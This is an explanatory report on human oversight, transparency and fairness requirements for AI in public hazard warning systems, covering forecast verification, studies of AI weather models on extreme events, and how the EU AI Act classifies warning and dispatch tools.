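# Human Oversight, Transparency and Fairness Requirements for AI in Public Warning Systems

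## How public warning systems work and where AI is used in them

A public warning system is what a government uses to tell people that a flood, storm, earthquake, fire or other danger is coming and what they should do about it. The term covers identifying who is at risk, detecting or forecasting the danger, alerting people, and the action people then take. By November 2026, 136 countries (70 per cent of the total) reported having a system that covers several kinds of danger, 17 more than in March 2025 (Global Issues, *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives*, 2026). The UN's Early Warnings for All initiative aims to protect everyone on Earth with such systems by the end of 2027.

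Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in parts of the warning chain. Because an error can lead to deaths, UN agencies and some lawmakers attach three conditions to its use: human oversight, transparency and fairness. Human oversight means that a named person has the authority, information and time to approve, change, stop or cancel an alert that AI has helped to produce. Transparency means that the people who run, check or depend on the system can find out where it uses AI, how well the AI performs and how a given alert was produced. Fairness means that people at equal risk get equally timely, accurate and usable alerts, whatever their language, income, disability or address.

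### One flood alert from start to finish

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, divides a warning system into four parts: risk knowledge, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness. Suppose heavy rain will push a river over its banks on Thursday in a town of 40,000 people.

Work on that alert began years earlier. Engineers surveyed the flood plain, and the town's planners mapped which streets, which school and which care home the water would reach at each river level. They also decided what level counts as dangerous, such as 5.2 metres on the town gauge. A mistake at this stage affects every later stage. If the planners left an informal settlement off the map, even a perfect forecast will not produce an alert for it.

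On Monday the national hydrological service runs its river model, which gives a 60 per cent chance that the river will pass 5.2 metres. A forecaster compares this with other models and with the gauges upstream, then decides the official forecast. An alert goes out when the forecast probability or severity reaches the alert threshold, which managers set beforehand, ideally with the people who will have to act on the alerts.

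The issuing authority, the body legally entitled to alert the public, decides whether to do so. Depending on the country, this may be the weather service, a civil protection agency or a mayor. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) includes this requirement in its definition of the third part of a warning system, which calls for communication "by an official source". Within the authority, a duty officer (the person on shift) reviews the evidence, draws the warning area on a map and approves, changes or stops the message.

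The officer issuing an alert usually enters it once, in an international data format called the Common Alerting Protocol. The format has separate fields for the type of danger, area, urgency, severity, certainty, expiry time and instructions, and it can carry the text in several languages. Because the fields are standard, the same message can feed phones, television captions, sirens and road signs without anyone retyping it. Errors in the message, such as a wrong warning area or a bad translation, spread just as easily.

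Phones receive alerts by cell broadcast or location-based SMS. With cell broadcast, the masts in the chosen area transmit the alert to every compatible phone in range at once. The operator needs no phone numbers, and heavy network traffic does not delay the message. With location-based SMS, the operator identifies the phones in the area and texts each one, which takes longer when there are many. In its *Emergency Telecommunications and EW4All Cheatsheet*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, counted 45 countries with one or the other and 13 more developing them. In Italy, the phone makes a distinctive sound and blocks its other functions until the owner opens the message, according to Eco-Business' *How effective are early warning systems when disasters strike?*. Broadcasters read the alert out or run it across the screen. Sirens reach people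 who have no phone or are asleep, but they give no details, so they help only those who already know what the sound means.

The fourth part is preparedness. The town's emergency manager opens shelters, the police close the low-lying road, and the care home calls its buses. Finally, each household decides whether to leave.

### What AI does in each part

In *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, a report by the Early Warnings for All partners, ITU gives an example for each of the four parts. For risk knowledge, a team on Tongatapu, Tonga's main island, used a pre-trained AI model to map and count buildings and coconut trees, then simulated flooding on the map so that officials could plan evacuations. In the communication example, AI was used to count people rather than to send alerts. ITU and its partners combined an AI-generated population map of Liberia, at a resolution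 of 100 metres, with flood maps and the positions of mobile masts to show where people at risk live beyond the reach of a mobile alert.

The preparedness example is weaker because it is only loosely related to helping people evacuate before a flood. In Colombia's Atrato river basin, residents mark the locations of conservation projects on paper maps, and an AI tool converts their drawings into digital data.

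AI has advanced furthest in forecasting. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Google executives Matias and Brandt (2026) report that the company's river model covers about 150 countries and gives up to seven days' notice, including on rivers with no gauge. WMO has piloted AI flood forecasting with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. In its overview, *Artificial intelligence*, WMO says that AI is already part of daily and medium-range weather forecasting, but that many tools for forecasting the next few hours or the coming season are still on trial.

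Research is similarly lopsided. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 324 papers and found that 55 per cent concerned risk knowledge, 38 per cent forecasting, 6 per cent communication and 1 per cent preparedness. About 79 per cent of the case studies it could place on a map were pure research, and the rest were prototypes or systems in use.

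For setting requirements, how the AI's output is used matters more than which part of the warning chain it comes from. AI that forecasts produces a probability or a map, and a person or a rule then determines whether the public is warned. AI that triggers alerts sends the message automatically once its output crosses a threshold. Google's earthquake alerts work this way, with Android phones setting them off within seconds of sensing the first waves. Automatic alerts are older than AI, since a float switch wired to a siren does the same thing, but AI makes the rule harder to inspect. AI that writes alerts drafts or translates the text, and it can fail even when the forecast is right, for example by sending people towards the water.

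China's MAZU (Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap, Universal) system, which the Shanghai Meteorological Service built with the China Meteorological Administration, combines several of these functions. According to ITU, it offers risk databases, monitoring and forecasting tools, AI-generated reports on disaster conditions, and emergency guidelines tailored to the user's role. Professional departments get a dedicated machine, sectors such as ports and shipping get a tablet, and the public gets an app with alerts and evacuation guidance for the user's location. An authority that buys such a package needs more than one oversight rule for it, because a resident who gets an evacuation route on a phone mostly cannot question it the way an expert can question a forecast on the dedicated machine.

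### Hurricane Melissa

The best-documented case of AI in an operational warning chain is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work that season. A conventional model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion on a supercomputer. An AI model starts from the same state but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather, and runs much faster. The two make different kinds of error, which is useful to forecasters, as Hogsett explained in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

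Google DeepMind's experimental model produced an ensemble, a set of 50 scenarios for the same storm. The share of scenarios in which an event occurs serves as a rough probability of that event. On the morning of 25 October, about three days before landfall, Melissa was just short of hurricane strength, but it reached Category 5, the top of the scale, in roughly 40 of the 50 scenarios. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, reported that count in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) but wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". For the next day or so, the AI models predicted a track west or west-southwest, while the conventional models predicted one west-northwest towards Jamaica. Papin forecast a peak of 155 mph, at the upper end of Category 4. This was near the top of the range of model forecasts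 and closest to the Google average, which had been among the Center's best guides to intensity that year.

Soon afterwards, the Center forecast a Category 5 hurricane. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the Center gave almost three days' notice of a landfall at that strength, and that its track forecast from four days out was wrong by only about 11 nautical miles. Melissa came ashore on 28 October with winds of 185 mph. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) puts the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall at 80 per cent five days ahead and near 100 per cent three days ahead. Papin's count at about three days was still 40 in 50, or 80 per cent. A later model run may explain the gap, but buyers should note that the higher figure comes from the developer.

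Hogsett himself warns against judging a model by one storm, and the whole season gives a better test. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in the Atlantic the Google average slightly beat the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, while the official intensity forecasts matched it or did better. The official forecasts also caught more cases of rapid intensification, the sudden strengthening that made Melissa so dangerous, than any of the models the Center had in real time. The forecasters therefore improved on the models at predicting rapid intensification, which was the hardest problem, but made no measurable improvement on short-range tracks.

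An AI model can forecast one quantity well and another poorly. During one hurricane season, the European weather centre's AI model beat its conventional counterpart on storm tracks but showed essentially no skill on intensity, as Local 10 reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its accuracy on tracks therefore gave duty officers no reason to trust its wind speed forecasts.

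### Lead times

Lead time, the time between an alert and the arrival of the danger, limits how much checking a person can do, and it varies greatly. The figures below come from Tiggeloven and colleagues, from Matias and Brandt (city and river floods), and from the US practice that Cangialosi and colleagues describe (hurricanes).

| Danger | Notice |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | Often seconds |
| Flash flood in a city | Up to 24 hours |
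| Hurricane (US coast) | Watch about 48 hours ahead, warning 36 hours ahead |
| River flood | Up to 7 days |
| Volcanic eruption | Days to weeks, where there are early signs |
| Drought | Weeks to months |

Some of these numbers are forecast horizons, meaning how far ahead a model predicts, and people get less warning than that. Google's cyclone model forecasts 15 days ahead, but a US hurricane warning comes 36 hours before the winds, because an alert at 15 days would usually name the wrong place. The time an authority spends deciding shortens the warning further. A 20-minute review makes little difference for a river flood, but it would make an earthquake alert too late to be useful.

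### Whether warnings work

The figure officials quote most often is from UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), which reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems than in countries with limited ones. The November 2026 update puts the ratio at 6.1, according to EcoPortal's *Anticipar los desastres con alertas integrales reduce 6,1 veces las víctimas fatales* (2026). This comparison between countries cannot show that warnings account for the whole difference. UNDRR notes that warning systems are more comprehensive where countries have more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk, and those strategies also save lives.

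A 2026 systematic review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, applied a stricter test to the assumption that early warning systems work. The reviewers started with around 25,000 studies on early warnings for extreme weather and climate events, and only 111 met their criteria. Gavin White of the Risk-informed Early Action Partnership, which promotes early warning and early action, discusses the review in *Do early warning systems work?* and answers "It depends" in the headline. The 111 studies are spread over many hazards and countries, so they are modest support for a belief that White says hardly anyone in his field questions. The drop from 25,000 doesn't measure the quality of the research, because any systematic review discards most of what its first search finds.

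Whether a warning system protects people depends partly on its last stage, when people receive an alert and act on it. PreventionWeb's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* draws on 15 studies in 14 countries to explain why alerts often fail to lead to protective action, especially in isolated, marginalised or poor communities. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's October 2026 poll, *Warned but not ready*, also points to a need for alerts through several channels and for investment in household preparedness. AI work is concentrated in the earlier forecasting stage. A better forecast saves lives only if the message reaches people who can act on it, so a supplier's forecast scores are weak evidence that the whole system protects anyone.

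### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Those scores still matter, and almost all of them come from one small table. Suppose the town's authority looks back over 1,000 days:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert in time** | 8 (hits) | 4 (false alarms) | 12 |
| **No alert in time** | 2 (misses) | 986 | 988 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A miss is a dangerous event for which the authority sent no adequate alert in time, so a flood counts as a miss if the alert arrives after the water. A false alarm is an alert for a danger that did not occur. The detection rate is the share of dangerous events that had a timely alert, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent, which leaves a miss rate of 20 per cent. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that were false alarms, here 4 of 12, or 33 per cent. Some suppliers instead quote false alarms as a share of quiet days, which makes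 the system look better, with a figure of 0.4 per cent in this table. Overall accuracy makes it look better still, because the system was right on 994 days out of 1,000, but a system that never sent an alert would have been right on 990.

If the authority lowers its alert threshold, it will warn of some floods it would have missed but also send more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm ratio.

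Both rates also rest on very few events, because dangerous floods are rare. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives the range of true rates that fits what the authority saw. With an observed rate p from n events, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a system that caught 8 floods out of 10, this gives a true detection rate of about 49 to 94 per cent, so the system may catch nearly every flood or miss half of them. A rival that caught 6 of 10 has an interval of 31 to 83 per cent, so ten floods are too few for the authority to decide which of the two to buy. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of 72 per cent. With 80 out of 100 the range narrows to 71 to 87 per cent, but one town might wait a century for that many floods. The formula also assumes that floods are independent,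 but those from the same wet winter are not, so the real uncertainty is wider.

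## Why oversight, transparency and fairness are made conditions of use

An authority with only ten floods on record cannot tell from its own figures whether an AI system is good enough to rely on. UN agencies and scientific advisers ask for safeguards in addition to a good score, and they give different reasons for each, some stronger than others.

### Who sets the conditions

In their 2026 report on AI in warning systems, ITU, UNDRR, WMO and the Red Cross federation (IFRC) call for "human oversight for life-safety decisions" and "clear accountability frameworks". They also want AI design to be "equity-driven", by which they mean that tools should work in several languages and on poor connections, and that developers should design them with the communities at risk. They describe AI as an enabling technology that still depends on strong institutions and human expertise.

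WMO is more concerned with who speaks to the public. In October 2025, its Congress adopted a call that stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of national weather and hydrological services and said that AI must complement existing forecasting methods rather than replace them (WMO, 2025). In its overview of AI, WMO adds that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and interpreting its uncertainty. WMO works chiefly through the national services, so it has an institutional interest in preserving their single voice. A single voice also helps the public, since a family that gets one instruction from the weather service and another from an app may lose time deciding which to believe.

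In *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025) propose the FATES principles of fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics and sustainability. They warn that governments could come to depend on a few private companies for essential warning infrastructure, a point that carries some weight because several of them work at Amazon Web Services. Tiggeloven and colleagues offer guiding questions instead of rules, asking about bias in the data, whether everyone in the warning chain understands what the AI does, and who oversees it. But they insist that people must keep ultimate oversight of warning decisions "regardless of automation level". They found almost no such safeguards in the papers they reviewed.

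SAPEA, a body of European science academies, produced *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) after the European Commission's emergency centre asked its scientific advisers for a review. The report concludes that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, but is not yet well suited to new situations, situations without suitable training data, or moral choices and trade-offs. Its policy options include stronger oversight, transparency and bias mitigation.

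These documents have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Markus Reichstein is the lead author of the FATES paper, a co-author of the guiding questions and a member of SAPEA's working group. WMO wrote or co-wrote all three of the UN texts. None of the documents is binding in itself, and the binding rules come from laws and regulators.

### The argument for human oversight

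A machine-learning model is dependable only where conditions resemble its training data. The deadliest events are rare, so the data contain few of them, and Reichstein and colleagues point out that some climate hazards have never occurred before. A model may also give no reliable sign that conditions differ from its training data. A duty officer has other evidence, such as upstream gauges, a second model or a phone call from the lock-keeper, and may notice what the model has missed. The officer should therefore have the power to change or stop the model's output.

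The last step of the argument, that the officer will notice the AI's mistakes, gets the least attention in the statements of principle. Without that step, the argument shows only that AI makes mistakes.

Human oversight is also required because someone has to be responsible for the decision to issue or withhold an alert. An alert can force a care home to evacuate and a town's shops to close, and a missed flood can kill people. Software cannot explain the decision to an inquiry afterwards or bear the consequences, so a person has to. Setting the alert threshold also requires a value judgement. If a town regards a missed flood as 20 times worse than a false alarm, it should issue an alert whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5 per cent. A model can estimate the probability of a flood, but people have to choose the ratio of 20 and be able to defend it.

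This second argument would hold even for a perfect model, but it supports a weaker requirement than the first. An official can meet the requirement for responsibility by setting the rule for an automatic siren and answering for it, without approving each alert.

### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

In the first large test of the claim about rare events, AI forecasts did worse than physics-based ones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the most extreme values for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the years that developers used to train most of the models. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring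 grid squares. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Over all of 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the models' predictions near the most extreme weather in the training data. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

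Another explanation is that these three models give a single number and were trained to minimise squared error. The best way to do that is to predict the average of everything that might happen, which tones down extremes. Suppose, for example, that temperature is measured as a departure from normal, in standard deviations, and that a physics forecast H has the same normal distribution as the weather and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then 0.8H, which contains exactly the same information as H. Its mean squared error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, against 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40 for H, so it has the smaller error over the year. But on days that turned out 3 standard deviations hotter than normal, H averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while the toned-down forecast averages 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. The toned-down forecast falls short by 1.08 instead of 0.6, and its shortfall grows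 in proportion to the heat, much as Zhang and colleagues observed.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removed this handicap by converting every model's output into probabilities with the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-level thresholds. These results show what the models could offer after correction, and forecasters may not get the same performance from them today.

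The comparison also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against its own starting conditions, which is common practice. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference data for every model. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors when it was HRES's starting conditions. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the weakness of those AI models on wind appears to be real.

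Newer AI models produce ensembles, so they can assign a probability to a record instead of averaging it out. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-scenario physics-based ensemble, using forecasts over land in 2022 up to five days ahead. Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every scenario in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, every physics-based scenario in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one reached.

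Two other results in the study make the AI lead look smaller. Many weather services apply a statistical correction to the physics ensemble, and a simple version of it cut the physics misses to 9 to 16 per cent, about as low as AI, although it overestimated the chance of records. At 5,778 weather stations, 50 to 52 per cent of records were hotter than every AI scenario, against 62 to 63 per cent for physics. Part of the reason is that a thermometer measures one spot, while the forecast covers a grid square about 25 km across. Even so, for about half the records measured at the stations, a duty officer looking only at the AI ensemble would have seen no scenario that hot.

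Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four AI ensembles for 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat records, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF's two days ahead, but only 2 to 10 per cent better at ten days. Their lead was larger for records broken by a large margin, though only 28 cases remained at the largest margin. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell. It was better at avoiding false alarms, which would help an authority that has too many of them more than one that is missing heatwaves.

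Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer misses. The two teams judged forecasts against different datasets, which often disagree about extremes. Of 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 in 2022, only 317,268 were also records in the other dataset. Changing the dataset can change which forecasts score better. Three of the four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested generally did worse than physics-based forecasts at the threshold for a heat record when judged against HRES's starting conditions instead of ERA5, though they mostly did better for records broken by a wide margin. The two that Wessel and colleagues tested gave worse probabilities of a heat record than physics-based forecasts for midnight UTC when judged against ERA5, but better ones for noon. Both still did better when judged at weather stations. A supplier's claim about extremes therefore means little unless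 the supplier names the data behind it.

| Extreme | Newer AI ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Heat | Ahead on each study's main yardstick and at weather stations; some models fall behind when the yardstick changes |
| Cold | Mostly ahead: 34 to 41 per cent better two days out (Van Velthoven and colleagues) |
| Wind | Mixed: three models 16 to 19 per cent better two days out, one 29 per cent worse (Van Velthoven and colleagues) |
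| Heavy rain | Neither study tested it |
| Tropical cyclones | Neither study tested them |

On one year of evidence, the newer models have largely closed the gap in forecasting heat, and they are ahead when judged against station measurements. One likely reason is that a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another, so the training data for a global model includes something similar. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, reports that models can learn from other regions in this way. This does not help with an event that has no precedent anywhere.

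The evidence is weakest for rain, which matters most to the town on the river. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) describes research from South Korea and Europe in which AI forecasts put the rain in the right place but underestimated its heaviest bursts. A flood forecast based on them could identify the right river but get its water level wrong.

The case for oversight should therefore rest on a modest premise, that any model will sometimes be badly wrong when it matters most, with no sign of the error. This is enough to justify a human check, as long as the person checking has evidence that the model lacks. Supporters of oversight often make the stronger claim that AI does worse than physics-based models on rare events, but that is out of date for heat, and SAPEA's conclusion about new situations was too broad in that respect.

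### The argument for transparency

Someone who gets a flood alert at 3 a.m. cannot check the forecast before leaving the house. They can at best confirm that the message is official, and then they have to trust it. That trust is reasonable only if somebody else was able to check the system beforehand and can find out what happened afterwards. To do this, those people need to know where the system uses AI, how well the AI has performed and how it contributed to a given alert. Tiggeloven and colleagues ask for a record of whether a person or an AI component triggered each warning, so that investigators can audit it and determine who is liable.

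So the argument supports disclosure to people with the time and skill to use it, such as forecasters, auditors and researchers. It is a much weaker argument for labelling the alert itself "AI-generated", because the label doesn't help a resident judge whether a flood is coming.

A good track record is a strong reason to trust a model for daily temperature forecasts without examining how it works, because a service collects thousands of results a year. Dangerous floods are too rare to establish a reliable detection rate. Where results are scarce, an auditor also has to examine how the system reached its output. WMO acknowledges that some AI output is difficult to explain or physically inconsistent. Reichstein and colleagues suggest building the warning chain in separate modules, with checkpoints between forecasting the weather, estimating the impact and writing the message, so that an investigator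 can at least find the stage that failed.

### The argument for fairness

Unlike a private company, which may choose its customers, a public authority owes protection to everyone in its area, and people who get no alert usually cannot switch to another supplier. The data AI learns from are uneven. Ground measurements are more plentiful in the Global North, and information on local vulnerability is even patchier. Errors are therefore likely to fall more heavily on some people than on others, and an average can hide this. For example, if a system warns of 90 per cent of floods in time for the nine in ten residents who live near river gauges, but only 50 per cent for everyone else, its overall detection rate is still 86 per cent.

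The comparison of heat forecasts gives this some support. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics ensemble was largest in Asia and smallest in Africa and the southern mid-latitudes. WeatherGen's advantage on records shrank to 1 or 2 per cent in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. But Australia is not short of weather stations, so thin data cannot be the whole explanation. AI still outperformed the uncorrected physics ensemble in every region, so people in Africa also gained from it, though less.

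A duty to protect everyone supports a minimum standard for all and a serious effort to close the gap between places, but it doesn't support withholding an improvement until the benefits are equal. Suppose a new model raises the detection rate from 70 to 90 per cent in the town and from 40 to 50 per cent in the hill villages. The gap widens from 30 points to 40, yet everyone is safer. If an authority refused the model for the sake of equality, more villagers would go without a warning.

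### Objections

Reichstein and colleagues acknowledge that traditional warning systems have some of these problems too. The physics ensemble missed London's record, and in Germany's 2021 floods conventional water-flow models partly failed because they left out debris. It seems inconsistent for an authority to require audits and explanations for AI but not for a 20-year-old river model that nobody at the office fully understands.

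This objection is largely right, and the sensible response is to base the conditions on what a system is allowed to do, whatever technology it uses. AI models still differ from older models in two ways. Forecasters have decades of experience with how the older models go wrong. AI models also tend to fail on the same events. Zhang and colleagues found that the three they tested made errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because the models had learned from the same data. A second AI model is therefore a weaker check on the first than it appears, which is a good reason to run a physics-based model as well. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen already depend on ECMWF's physics-based estimate of the current weather as their starting point.

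Another objection is that people fail too. Stress and haste make human biases worse, as Reichstein and colleagues note, whereas developers can build and test an AI system in calm conditions. During the same German floods, the weather service issued timely and correct warnings, but the authorities did not take adequate measures.

Requiring a person to approve every alert can make a warning system less accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI system on its own would catch 80 of 100 floods. A duty officer who must approve every alert catches half of the 20 it would miss, but wrongly stops one in ten of its correct alerts. The total is 80 + 10 − 8 = 82, a gain of only two floods. If the model improves until it catches 95, the same officer adds 2.5 floods and loses 9.5, and the total falls to 88. The officer would also stop some false alarms, which this count leaves out. But a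 review that helps with a mediocre model can do harm with a good one, and nobody can know which is happening without measuring it. The US hurricane forecasters beat the models at one task and not at another, so the effect of review may vary even within one office. Human approval therefore cannot be assumed always to make alerts safer. The argument from responsibility still holds, because somebody has to answer for the rule under which the system operates.

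The objection with the most lives at stake is that these conditions could delay the use of AI. About three in ten countries still report no warning system that covers several kinds of danger. People there may have no forecast at all without an imperfect AI one, and AI can produce forecasts for places that conventional systems serve badly, including rivers without gauges. Conditions written for a rich country's weather service, with a full night shift and a legal department, could leave these people unprotected for years.

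Delaying the use of AI can do harm, which the statements of principle rarely mention. Hasty use can too, since repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore the siren. How much harm a bad forecast does depends mostly on what the authority uses it for. In Malawi, according to WMO, forecasters now run a Norwegian AI model locally, compare its output with their existing forecasts and judge whether it is useful for warnings. They can start this work before anyone has proved the model fit to trigger an alert, and a long list of conditions at this stage would protect almost nobody.

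### What to require before any use, and what to tighten later

"Condition" can mean an entry requirement, which an authority must meet before it uses the AI at all, or a graded requirement, which gets stricter as the AI is given more control. A graded requirement would be stricter for a system that sends alerts to 40,000 phones by itself than for one that only adds to the advice a forecaster receives. The official wording mixes the two meanings. The UN partners ask for oversight of "life-safety decisions", which is a graded requirement based on the consequences of a decision. WMO says that rigorous verification is essential before operational use, which sounds like an entry requirement but leaves open how much verification is enough.

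The argument from responsibility supports requiring a named official to answer for the AI from the first day, even if it only advises, because a reassuring forecast can lead a duty officer not to send an alert. The authority should also record what the AI produced and who relied on it, since nobody can reliably reconstruct this after a disaster. For fairness, it should know before using the system which communities the system does not cover or has never been tested on, and have another way of warning them. All of this is cheap enough for a small weather service to do.

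The argument from rare events supports graded requirements. A forecaster who compares an AI forecast with two others has a fair chance of catching a bad error. When the AI sends the alert itself, the error goes directly to the public. Systems should therefore need more testing, more independent checks, more detailed explanations and more evidence on separate groups as fewer steps separate the model from the public. Human approval of each alert should also depend on the AI's role, but it can't simply increase with the AI's authority, because some dangers leave no time for it. If "regardless of automation level" meant that a person must approve every message, it would rule out earthquake alerts, which have only seconds to arrive. Earthquake alerts can meet the requirement if it means that people set the rules, watch the results and can switch the system off.

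An authority should judge an AI system's role by how staff use it on shift, whatever the contract calls it. If a system was bought as an adviser, but a year later the night staff send whatever it suggests because they have no time to look at anything else, it is in effect deciding on alerts. The authority should then hold it to the stricter standard.

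## Which laws and official rules apply

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies a system mainly by the purpose its supplier declares, not by how staff use it on shift. Most of the Act's rules on oversight, transparency and fairness apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. An authority therefore has to compare the declared purpose with the Act's list of high-risk uses, and for most warning systems it will not find a match.

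Whoever runs a warning system should first check whether it counts as AI. A float switch does not, and neither does a river model that only solves equations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude physics-based models that use machine learning only to run faster. A model that has learned to forecast from past data, such as Google's, does count.

A system can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates. The Annex III entries closest to public warnings are point 5(d), which covers emergency calls and the dispatch of responders, and point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.

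The fullest guide to both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, so buyers should check whether the examples below are still in it. The guidelines are not binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

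### Emergency calls and dispatch

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. A flood alert goes to residents, so on a plain reading point 5(d) does not cover it. The European Commission likewise excludes tools such as those that identify flood-prone regions, model the spread of wildfires, or monitor weather and seismic activity. It considers a system that predicts where responders will be needed high-risk only if the supplier specifically intends it to decide when or where to send them.

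A link to dispatch can make a prediction tool high-risk. The Commission classes a wildfire tool as high-risk if it predicts where a fire will go and also triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to put them, even if staff still make the decision. But it exempts a tool that interprets flood or wildfire data before a probable emergency so that commanders can position firefighters or flood barriers in advance. The exemption comes from Article 6(3)(d), which covers preparatory tasks.

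These two examples are hard to tell apart because both tools help people decide where to send resources. The difference seems to be that the flood tool gives analysts and a commander early information to evaluate and confirm, while the wildfire tool proposes the allocation itself. In the example town, a tool that shows on Monday which districts the river will probably reach would be preparatory. If it ranked streets for the rescue boats on Thursday, it would probably be high-risk.

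Adding an official's signature does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In the Commission's view, human involvement can at most help to show that the AI's task is preparatory or narrow. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system, and it cannot use the exception for AI that profiles people.

Splitting the system into modules does not avoid high-risk classification either, because the Commission assesses the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision. An authority that connects its flood forecast to the fire service's dispatch software may therefore make the forecast part of a high-risk system. It may also take on the supplier's legal duties, because Article 25 transfers them to whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act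 in July, obliges the original supplier to provide documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for such a clause before connecting the product to other systems.

None of the examples in the Commission's draft covers a system that both tells residents to evacuate and calls out the evacuation buses. The alert alone does not dispatch anyone, but calling out the buses arguably does, because the draft counts organisations that carry out evacuations as possible first response services. The draft's rule on combined systems suggests that the whole system would be high-risk.

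### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Weather services and flood defences are not on the list. Under the European Commission's narrow reading, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an operator that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same system can therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out.

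Two of the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems are similar to flood warning systems. One links live water levels to the management of locks where they affect road traffic, for instance when there is a risk of flooding. The other predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. But the Commission states on its help page for the Act that a tool that warns an electricity control room of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it only gives the operators more options and the grid can run safely without it.

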